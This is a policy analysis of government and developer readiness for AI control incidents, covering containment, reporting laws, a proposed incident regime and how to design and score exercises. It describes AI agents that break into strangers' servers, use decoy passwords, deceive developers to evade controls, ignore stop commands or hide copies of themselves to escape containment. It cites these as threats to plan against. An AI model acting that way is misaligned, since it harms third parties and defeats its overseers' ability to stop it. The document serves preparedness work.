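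Class 0 also fits awkwardly with his definition because it includes events that a developer can easily stop without help. Regaining control is not extremely costly in these cases, and most of them would be control incidents.

After containing a system, officials still have to make sure no copy of it survives, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. If they reconnected a network while a copy remained on it, they would have to contain it again. His example is a system that hides pieces of itself on people's home devices and reassembles them when the news reports that restrictions are ending. That scenario is speculative, but an assessor can ask the more ordinary question of who would decide to reconnect the network, and on what evidence.

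He also argues that resilience makes officials more willing to act. Ministers will hesitate to cut a region's network for three days if they believe hospital patients would die, but they may not if they know the hospitals can manage for a week. An assessor can therefore ask how long hospitals, waterworks and food distributors could work without the network, and when they last tested this. Gruetzemacher calls such investments politically tractable, and they would also help in storms and cyberattacks. But backup supplies cost money every year, and as with Mengesha's point about standby staff, whoever pays for them bears the full cost while others share the benefit.

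Assessors should not credit governments today with any of the three global, last-resort options against a rogue AI that Michael Vermeer considered in a RAND study (2025). The options are disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the internet worldwide, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. The pulse would damage the systems that deliver power, food, water and medical care, and Gruetzemacher expects that an emergency shutdown of such infrastructure would affect billions of people. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considered a complete shutdown of the internet particularly difficult. Among the specialised tools, a "hunter/killer" AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, which would make it a second danger. Another tool would spread through computers and compete with the rogue AI for their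 resources, but Vermeer was unsure that it could compete effectively.

### The US plans

In January 2025 CISA published an AI playbook through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other agencies, after testing the ideas in tabletop exercises. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. Its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, quoted by Raunak and Cihon, covers an occurrence that endangers an AI system, another system that the AI system enables or creates, or information stored on any of these. This leaves out most control incidents. For example, it doesn't cover a developer's agent breaking into a stranger's server, because that server is neither an AI system nor one that an AI system enables or creates.

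The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further by calling on the government to add AI to existing incident-response doctrine, for both agencies and companies, so that a failing AI system would do little damage to essential services. It assigned NIST to work with industry on standards, response frameworks, best practices and the technical equipment of response teams. The plan's example of equipment is the "fly-away kit", a set of tools that a team can carry to the site of an incident. An assessor can ask to see a kit and ask whether anything in it would help to investigate an AI agent.

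The agencies' ten practices of October 2026 partly answer the plan. NIST Internal Report 8621, announced on 2 November, describes how much remains to be done. It summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants, so it records informed opinion about the gaps rather than measuring them.

One gap is in containing AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several tools and connected services. They suggested instead revoking everything the agent is authorised to do, wherever it is running.

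A government department may have bought its AI service from a reseller, while the model's developer or a cloud company holds the records needed as evidence. The participants wanted contracts to include notification duties, audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence. An assessor can test access to these records by choosing one AI service that a department uses and asking for yesterday's logs. If staff need a day to work out which supplier has the logs, they would face the same delay in an incident.

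NIST plans work in six areas. It will revise its incident-response manual, set up a community to compare lessons, bring together developers and evaluators of highly capable agents, review its guidance on logs and information sharing, study how to trace what AI systems do, and keep looking for new gaps. These are reasonable priorities, but MeriTalk notes that the road map sets no deadlines, so nobody can say whether NIST is on schedule. An assessor should count the planned guidance only once it exists.

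### Who leads, and whether CISA has the staff

A 2016 presidential directive divided the lead role in responding to significant cyberattacks. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, was to pursue the attacker, and the Department of Homeland Security, which now includes CISA, was to help the victim. This division is poorly suited to a control incident, because there may be no attacker to pursue and the company that needs the most help may also be the one whose AI agent did the damage.

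According to The Vanguard USA, under the October guidance developers should report cybersecurity incidents to CISA where the law requires it, and voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA. But voluntary guidance for developers can't put anyone in charge of the response. CISA can give binding orders on cybersecurity to civilian federal agencies but has no such general power over private companies, and NIST's practices are advice. CISA looks like the natural lead for the part of an incident that involves a break-in. For the rest, an assessor should ask the White House who would lead, and then ask CISA, NIST and the NSA whether they would give the same answer.

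CISA's headcount has also fallen by 28 per cent, from 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. Other accounts put the loss at about a third. When Congress failed to fund CISA's parent department in early 2026, only about 40 per cent of the remaining staff, or roughly 950 people, kept working. Acting director Nick Andersen told a House committee that six technical specialists, from teams such as the one that hunts for intruders, had resigned on a single day. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the earlier cuts had included members of CISA's red teams. Meanwhile, CISA took on new work, including a classified system for evaluating which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny.

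The agency is now hiring. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. By late November, the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. If nobody else leaves, adding 600 people to the March headcount would give about 2,990, still some 300 below January 2025. However, the administration's 2027 budget proposal would reduce CISA's funding by around $700 million and eliminate about 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*.

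Total headcount is a crude measure of whether CISA could handle an AI incident. Andersen reasonably says he wants the right people in the right roles and is not aiming at a number. Keeping four AI investigators on duty round the clock takes about 17 people working 40 hours a week each, before leave, so a few dozen specialists could matter more than several hundred general hires. But the published figures do not show how many such specialists CISA has. Five Democratic members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to examine the makeup of the workforce and the programmes that the cuts affected. Until someone publishes an answer, an assessor can say only that CISA can probably receive a report at night and that its ability to sustain a long AI investigation is unproven.

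### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China has added AI to the general emergency system it uses for earthquakes, accidents and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, containing the harm, and rebuilding while learning from what went wrong. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside infectious disease among the areas that need monitoring. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and suggest what to do in each phase.

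The advantage of this approach is that the roles and the means of mobilising people are in place before an AI incident happens. But the guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues say China's current measures mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophic risk. They propose requiring developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit to safeguards at each one. This would strengthen prevention more than response, and they compare it to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes.

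The best evidence of how China's authorities respond is their handling of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand a user and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents and shut them down as soon as they detected abnormal behaviour. Zhang and colleagues say that the regulators moved swiftly but do not say how many days they took. The episode shows that Beijing can restrict software inside bodies it controls, but not whether it could stop a private developer's agent that is already running on foreign servers.

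The European Union has more formal power over developers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. However, this is a regulatory power, and using it involves correspondence and evidence. The 27 national governments oversee the police, the electricity grids and most of the people who would respond to an emergency. Assessors should therefore establish who in Brussels would call those governments, if they work there, or who would take the call, if they work in a member state.

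The United Kingdom is stronger on technical judgement than on legal authority specific to AI. Its AI Security Institute employs researchers who test the most capable models, but it relies on companies for access. In a severe emergency, ministers can make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. The Act is broad enough to be useful, but its drafters did not have AI agents in mind. As an exercise, an assessor could ask government lawyers to draft a regulation that orders a data centre to disconnect a customer, and time how long it takes.

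### Contacts between governments

An AI agent can cross a border before officials find a diplomat's phone number. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct link the following year, and operators tested it every hour. But a working line doesn't guarantee that anyone will talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

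The US–China channel for AI incidents, which became public in September 2026, should have to pass similar tests. An assessor in either country can ask who staffs it at night, whether that person can read a technical message, and whom they would wake. The two sides also need to agree in advance on a minimal message, such as "An agent from one of our companies is running on these machines in your country. Please isolate them and keep the logs." Without such an agreement, each government may hesitate to send anything, because it would be admitting a failure and might reveal a weakness. Assessors should not count the channel as a capacity until the two sides have exchanged a test message and timed the reply.

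### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in May 2026 that people confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is continuous, and reporting means formally notifying an authority. Response means containing an event and recovering from it under time pressure, and the developer's own staff do most of this work.

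Suppose an agent uses a decoy password. The developer can share information by warning other developers about the trick, or report the incident by filing a form with a state office, but neither step stops the agent. The Forum warns governments not to assume that a duty to report creates the ability to respond, and recommends that they add response staff in step with the reports they expect to receive.

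It also warns that the activities can interfere with one another. If telling a competitor about a weakness triggers a legal duty to report it, companies will tell competitors less. If a report must state the cause and is due before the company knows it, the company will either guess or miss the deadline. A simple fix for the second problem is to ask for a short first notice, which may list the cause as unknown, and a fuller report later.

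The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about exploitable weaknesses, threats, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security. The Forum says that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples and has an interest in showing that voluntary sharing works. By May 2026 members were still sharing only with each other, and the Forum was only exploring how to include governments. It recommends voluntary channels for near-misses, which makes sense if those channels reach the people who need to know. In May, six companies could have learned from a near-miss that governments and smaller developers never heard about.

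### Reporting deadlines

Two US state laws and a voluntary EU code set the main deadlines for developers of the most capable models. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. A company that does not sign the EU's Code of Practice has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

| Text | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
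| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

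The definitions matter more than the numbers. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In the invented case, an agent logged in to a small firm's file server with the firm's own password, and nobody was hurt. California would probably not require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer in that way. The EU Code might, if the login counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. New York legislators revised the RAISE Act after the governor first signed it, so a developer should take the exact reporting trigger from the final text, not a summary.

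The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, while the EU's periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. Under the EU rules, a company that takes a month to connect a break-in with its own agent could still be on time if it reports within two days of making the connection.

Zhang and colleagues see the short deadlines as a way for authorities to respond rapidly. This is plausible for harm that builds over days, but even 24 hours is too long when an agent can copy files in minutes. The deadlines are better suited to oversight, and a company whose emergency plan only repeats them will call for help too late. The severity scale described earlier therefore gives the developer four hours to call its government contact about an external incident, and 15 minutes in an emergency. Penalties may not change this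 much, because the maximums Zhang and colleagues give, $1 million under SB 53 and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, are small sums for the largest developers.

### A national-security incident regime

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stronger federal system. He models it on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research because he argues that the worst AI incidents could also kill thousands of people within months.

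Before releasing a highly capable model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a serious threat. One claim in it might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Any event that weakens such a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. This would include a researcher showing that the model can give such help, even if nobody had attacked anything. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to make improvements.

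This would fill several of the gaps described above by giving one agency a clear role, catching near-misses, and letting one company's failure lead to repairs at the others. Senator Edward Markey introduced a more modest bill in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, it would create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks but have no regulatory power. The board could therefore explain an incident but not order anyone to fix the cause.

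One objection to Ortega's regime is the work and staff it would require. The developer of a highly capable model would have to write a case showing that the model poses no threat to national security, although Ortega says that the regime would place a minimal burden on developers whose systems pose no such threat and would tighten only as dangerous abilities appeared. The agency would also need experts who can check the case. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said that CISA probably needed around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. A new agency would have to compete with CISA and the developers for some of the same specialists.

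Secrecy is a harder problem. To investigate causes, the agency would need extensive access to models, including some access to their internal workings. That access would make the agency a target for spies and worry companies about their trade secrets. An agency concerned with national security might also classify its findings, whereas US aviation investigators publish their reports so that airlines not involved in an accident can learn from it. If an AI agent has entered a server, the server's owner needs to know which account it used and when, even if the rest stays secret. Congress could partly address this by requiring the agency to send affected parties an unclassified warning within a fixed time.

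The Frontier Model Forum's argument about over-reporting applies to Ortega's definition, though the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. An event need only "weaken" a claim by any amount, so every new trick for getting round a model's safeguards would count, because it weakens the claim that the safeguards work. If six developers each filed five reports a day and each report took two hours to assess, the agency would need seven or eight full-time analysts, and a serious report could wait behind 29 trivial ones. It would be better to reserve the 24-hour deadline for events that could lead to serious harm before the developer can repair the problem, and to collect the others in a monthly summary.

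The proposal's scope may be a bigger weakness than any of these. It covers publicly released models, but the roughly 30 cases that developers disclosed in 2026 happened during training or testing. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write national security cases for internal use. With that extension and a higher threshold for urgent reports, the regime looks worthwhile, provided the agency has staff on duty to act on a report at 05:30.

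## Designing, running and scoring exercises

An agency can test whether its staff would act on a report at 05:30 by sending them a practice one at that time. More ambitious exercises take some design. Many US organisations follow the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Organisers using HSEEP choose what to test, pick a type of exercise, write a scenario and decide what will count as success. They then watch the exercise, hold a debrief, assign corrections and test again. FEMA had emergencies such as chemical spills in mind, but little in the method depends on the hazard.

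### Choosing what to test

Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, starts by asking clients why they want an exercise, Billy Hurley reports in IT Brew. It helps if the client can name a weakness or a doubt, such as a poor plan for crisis communications. An answer like "We have to run one every year" gives the organisers nothing to design around. FEMA advises organisations to deal with known shortfalls in a capability before exercising it. A developer that knows it has nobody on duty at weekends, for example, should hire someone before it runs an exercise about a weekend incident.

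The doubt then has to become an objective that somebody can check. In FEMA's example, city staff must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification, using the city's own alert system and following its emergency plan. An observer can tell whether they did. If the objective were to "improve coordination with the cloud host", the participants could disagree about whether they had met it.

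Organisers who come from computer security may build exercises around an attack out of habit. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, reports that 95 per cent of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's AI agents, so the share may be different now. But a developer whose exercises all begin with a hacker never practises for the case in which its own system is at fault. In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role play involves no attacker. It begins with a data scientist discovering bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while the tool is being used to assess a video with grave geopolitical consequences.

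### Tabletop or functional

To review a plan, FEMA recommends a discussion, such as a tabletop exercise, and to test whether people can carry it out, an exercise in which they act. A drill tests one task, such as revoking an agent's credentials. A functional exercise tests several connected tasks in real time, usually without moving people or equipment. A full-scale exercise also involves moving them.

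A functional exercise can reveal problems that a tabletop exercise misses. Suppose an engineer says he can revoke an agent's credentials in ten minutes. In a tabletop exercise, the discussion would move on, but in a functional exercise he would try it, and might find that his administrator rights expired in June and spend 40 minutes looking for a colleague who still has them. A tabletop exercise is better at revealing that two managers both think they are in charge, and it needs only a room and an afternoon. It therefore makes sense to hold the tabletop exercise first, correct the plan, and drill the individual tasks before paying for a functional exercise.

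Functional exercises carry some risk. A practice stop command could reach a customer's service, and a practice warning could set off a real response at another company. FEMA advises organisers to mark exercise messages clearly and to agree on how to halt the exercise if a real emergency begins. In exercises for AI incidents, organisers can also replace the misbehaving agents with harmless programs running in a sealed copy of the system.

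### Writing the scenario

FEMA's organisers write the objectives first, because the scenario is meant to give participants a chance to meet them. They then list the messages that will convey each development, with the time, sender, delivery method, recipient, content, expected response and objective tested. FEMA calls a message that starts a new problem an "inject". If participants miss an important step, the organisers may send a contingency inject, such as a second phone call, to give them another chance. An evaluator should record that they needed it.

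A small group called the simulation cell plays everyone who isn't taking part, such as a hospital, a journalist or a minister's office. The organisers also keep a "ground truth" document with the facts of the imaginary event, so that they give consistent answers. When participants act earlier than planned, the organisers note the time and let them carry on.

Organisers can make an exercise harder by adding realistic obstacles. Betsy Soehren Jones, who runs exercises for energy companies, told Hurley that the obstacles she uses range from a chief information officer stuck in a lift to a simultaneous storm and cyberattack. Foard warns that the systems people use to coordinate may fail during an incident. Organisers can test for this by banning the office chat program halfway through the exercise.

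### A two-hour exercise

This hypothetical functional exercise tests the developer whose four-level severity scale appears earlier. The developer's duty engineer, incident lead and security officer take part, along with the cloud host's duty officer. Two organisers play everyone else, and three evaluators each time one objective. Twelve harmless programs stand in for agents, and one of them runs under an account that the duty engineer's usual dashboard doesn't show.

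The first ten minutes are a briefing on safety and rules. Play runs from 0:10 to 1:30, and the last half-hour is a debrief.

| Time | Development | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | A monitor reports that an agent is trying to log in to an unfamiliar server | The engineer stops all 12 agents within 15 minutes |
| 0:30 | Logs show that the agent entered a clinic's server; the incident lead's phone is dead | The developer gives the clinic the account name, source address and login times within 60 minutes |
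| 1:10 | One agent starts again on the cloud host's machines, and the stop command fails | The host isolates the machines within 5 minutes |

The limits come from the severity scale. For comparison, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's responders must pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. That is twice as long, but the default is worth copying because an engineer who can't decide still stops the agent.

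The failed stop is deliberately timed for when the security officer may still be talking to the clinic, because a team that can handle each problem separately may neglect one when both happen at once.

### Scoring it

Evaluators usually fill in a standard sheet with four ratings: performed without challenges (P), with some challenges (S), with major challenges (M), or unable to be performed (U). The same ratings appear in *Session 23 Handout Exercise Evaluation Guide Template EEG* (2023), from NDLTCA, an association of care homes in North Dakota, and in the Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026). Under the usual HSEEP definitions, the first three ratings all mean the participants achieved the objective. M means they did so but broke their own plan, created new dangers or got in the way of other work. U means they did not achieve the objective.

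| Objective | Limit | Result | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all 12 agents | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | Eleven stopped after 6 minutes; a colleague happened to remember the twelfth | S |
| Inform the clinic | 60 minutes | 42 minutes | The notice contained all three facts, and the clinic's administrator found the login | P |
| Isolate the host's machines | 5 minutes | 14 minutes | The host's officer waited for a request from a named executive | U |

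The evidence column matters as much as the rating. The developer met its limit for stopping the agents, but might have missed it if the colleague had been on holiday.

Averaging the ratings would hide the worst result. In the template from Secure Community Network (2024), a security organization for Jewish communities in North America, evaluators enter an overall rating as an average of points. If P earns four points and U earns one, the developer's average is (3 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2.67, which rounds to "performed with some challenges" even though the agent that ignored its stop command ran for 14 minutes. The developer should report the three ratings separately and treat the U as urgent.

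Organisers must set these limits before the exercise begins. Once people know that isolation took 14 minutes, they are likely to favour a target that the team has met, such as 15 minutes.

### From the debrief to the retest

Participants hold a debrief, which FEMA calls a hotwash, as soon as the exercise ends, while they still remember what they believed at each point. The organisers and evaluators then meet separately and combine their notes into a single timeline. FEMA advises them to establish what happened before asking why, and to record observations without naming individuals. If the notes named people, an engineer who feared for her job would be unlikely to admit a mistake such as forgetting an agent.

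The evaluators next look for the root cause of each failure. In the constructed exercise, the host's officer waited because his instructions required a request from a named executive. That requirement came from a contract clause that a lawyer had copied from an agreement about unpaid bills. Retraining the officer would not help, since he had followed his instructions, so the two companies need to change the clause.

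These findings go into an after-action report, and each correction then gets an owner and a deadline at a meeting. This step can easily go wrong, even in FEMA's own example of a good correction, in which a city will hold a seminar to clear up confusion about who does what in a chemical spill. The city has 90 days to plan the seminar and 105 days to identify whom to invite, but no deadline for holding it, so it could meet both deadlines without clearing up any confusion. A better correction for the developer would be: "By 1 March, the host will let its duty officers isolate machines at the request of our duty engineer. On 15 March, two people who missed the exercise will test this, with a limit of 5 minutes."

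One successful retest is weak evidence that the new clause works. Suppose the clause made no difference, and the host still isolates the machines in time on one occasion in three. It would pass a single retest a third of the time, but three in a row only one time in 27. The retests should also vary the time of day, the staff and the details of the incident, or the participants may just learn the scenario.

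### CISA's exercises with AI companies

In June 2024, the US government held its first exercise with industry on AI security incidents. CISA brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, for four hours. They came from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and from the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not disclose the details at the time, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes as standard practice.

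The most concrete result officials reported was modest. Clayton Romans of CISA told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact at each other in an AI incident. He told CyberScoop that part of the work was establishing a shared vocabulary with companies new to the field. Both are useful, and discussion is an easy way to get them.

A follow-up exercise tested a draft of CISA's AI playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the objectives for the two exercises: to explore opportunities for sharing information, examine companies' procedures, identify areas for improvement, and assess needs and priorities. None of these had a time limit or a standard, so the participants could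 hardly have failed. That was reasonable while CISA was gathering material for the playbook. Now that the playbook exists, CISA could test whether a company that follows it reaches the right official within, say, 30 minutes.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" series

The research organisation RAND has been running exercises about a government's first decisions in a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour tabletop runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the US president's senior national-security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

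In the opening turn, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the next turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have taken over factories.

The participants' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an uncontrolled AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The government could not easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so participants looked for actions that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data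 centres that the attacker might have compromised.

They also wanted to shut down the vulnerable machines but doubted that the government knew which ones those were or could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that owned them. They asked for a detailed response plan, backup systems, and a private channel to Beijing. In two of the runs they discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous, since some might be needed for the recovery.

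The link between blame and response is the most useful finding, because it emerged from the choices people made and appeared in every run. The demand for plans against a rogue AI is less surprising, since the RAND team had built the scenario around loss of control. The participants' belief that current capabilities are inadequate is an opinion, as nobody tried to shut anything down. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and analysts filled the other 33. In one run, 9 of the 12 participants were junior analysts, who may reason well about a crisis but can't show how a cabinet would behave in one.

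Smith and colleagues may give later groups something that earlier groups lacked, such as the ability to trace the attack quickly, and see whether it helps. This would be a good next step, and could begin to show which investments matter. Each version would need more than a few groups, because groups differ even when they are given the same version.

### FlowGPT in three European capitals

RAND Europe, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, used the same two-turn format with officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.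 In the second, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but it had no such leverage over the rival model.

Officials disagreed about when the attacks stopped being a routine problem for the cyber agencies and became a national crisis. With no agreed trigger, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, though Shamir and colleagues do not report how much. In a future session, an evaluator could record the minutes from the opening briefing to the first order, then repeat the session with a written trigger, such as "attacks have closed two hospitals", and compare the two times.

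Dealing with FlowGPT's developer was more awkward because the state had funded the company and promoted it as a national champion. Acting against it meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The government also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what the company chose to disclose. The officials faced a conflict of interest that more technical knowledge would only partly solve. A government in this position could arrange beforehand for someone other than the minister who funds the company to decide whether to restrict it. The participants saw that funding might also help, because a government can make disclosure a condition of its grants and contracts.

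They also concluded that giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk was more useful than warning the public broadly or staying silent, and that international negotiations were too slow to start during the crisis.

### Rehearsing the political aftermath

AI companies run their own exercises, but outsiders know little about them. In October 2026 Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios of a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. According to the article, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), the executives expect the trigger to be a large cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. They assume Democrats in Congress would then move quickly to shut AI down but would run into difficulties, including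 the economy's dependence on AI investment. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and the companies hope to shape the resulting laws.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", the spokesperson said, and are meant to help the company prepare for a variety of circumstances. The statement does not confirm that the exercises concern Congress. Anthropic declined to comment, and Axios's reporting is the only source for the account of its planning.

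Many insiders told Axios they expect a major event within 6 to 12 months. But Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, said a related warning by Anthropic's chief executive about a swarm of agents taking over the internet was "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* points out that large companies commonly rehearse for disruption.

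Planning for the aftermath of an incident is sensible, and clearly briefed legislators may write better laws. But a company could be fully prepared for a congressional hearing and still take an hour to stop an agent. When a developer says it runs preparedness exercises, an assessor should ask to see their objectives. Exercises that cover only press statements and legislation give no evidence about containment.

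The CISA and RAND exercises have a similar limit because all of them were discussions. A discussion can reveal that people disagree about who decides, that a plan is missing, or that two agencies have never met, but it can't show whether a stop command works, how long a cloud host takes to isolate a machine, or whether tired people make worse decisions on the third night. Even a functional exercise omits some of this, since participants usually know that it will end within hours and that nobody will be hurt.

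### Whether exercises improve performance

Research on health emergencies gives exercises qualified support. *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (2017), a review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues, found that exercises tend to increase participants' knowledge and confidence and to expose weaknesses in plans. Edbert Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of training for hospital staff and found that disaster drills helped staff learn procedures and revealed problems, but that the evidence was too weak for firm conclusions. Much of this research relies on participants' assessments of themselves. A nurse who feels better prepared after an exercise may be right, but she could feel the same way after an exercise that was too easy.

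Better evidence is hard to get because disasters are rare and differ from one another. Hospitals that hold many exercises may also have more money and better managers, so they might have done well without the exercises.

The evidence for debriefs is stronger. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli's *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) combined results from 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. But people in such studies usually repeat a similar task fairly soon, whereas a developer's staff may wait two years for a real emergency and then face one that nobody anticipated.

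AI developers could produce better evidence fairly easily, since they can stage a false alarm at any time. Suppose a developer has 12 on-call teams. It picks six at random to do an exercise in January, gives all 12 the same unannounced drill in February, and lets the other six do the exercise in March. If the trained teams stop the agents in 9 minutes on average and the untrained teams take 16, the exercise probably helped, provided the times within each group don't vary too widely. A second unannounced drill in August would show how much of the benefit had worn off.

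### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

An exercise can also find a problem without leading to any change. In October 2016 the UK held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of its response to a severe influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part, including ministers, officials, and health and emergency staff. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, with the country facing 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a pandemic that severe, and doubted that social care could cope if hospitals discharged large numbers of patients to make room.

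The report on Cygnus listed 22 detailed lessons. The National Audit Office found that the government had fully dealt with only eight by June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic and more than three and a half years after the exercise. Officials had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, so outsiders had little chance to press for the remaining changes.

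Between January and August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises in which travellers brought a new influenza virus back from China. Twelve states and many federal agencies, hospitals and companies took part. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. According to the draft after-action report, federal agencies were confused about who was in charge, states did not know how to request supplies, and the country couldn't make enough protective equipment for itself. Officials completed the draft in October 2019. The United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19 three months later, and all of these problems recurred.

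Judging the two governments alike would be unfair, because Britain had more than three years to act on its findings and the US had only three months. In that time, the US government could have settled who was in charge, but it could not have built an industry to make masks. In Betts's terms, the time it needed was longer than the time it had, and only an earlier exercise would have helped. For an AI developer, this is an argument for holding an exercise long enough before a more capable model arrives to fix the problems the exercise reveals.

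Neither case proves that exercises are useless, since nobody knows how the two countries would have done without them. Cygnus, like the UK's pandemic plans, also assumed influenza. The plans focused much more on coping with the sick than on preventing the spread of infection, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Even if officials had completed all 22 lessons from Cygnus, they would have lacked a large system for testing people and tracing their contacts.

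### Signs of a poor exercise

Some exercises give participants no way to fail. The objectives begin with "discuss" or "explore", the organisers supply the answer whenever somebody gets stuck, and the report praises everyone's commitment. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley that people who run an exercise without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable result. An assessor can request the score sheets from the last five exercises. If every objective has the top rating, the next exercise should be harder.

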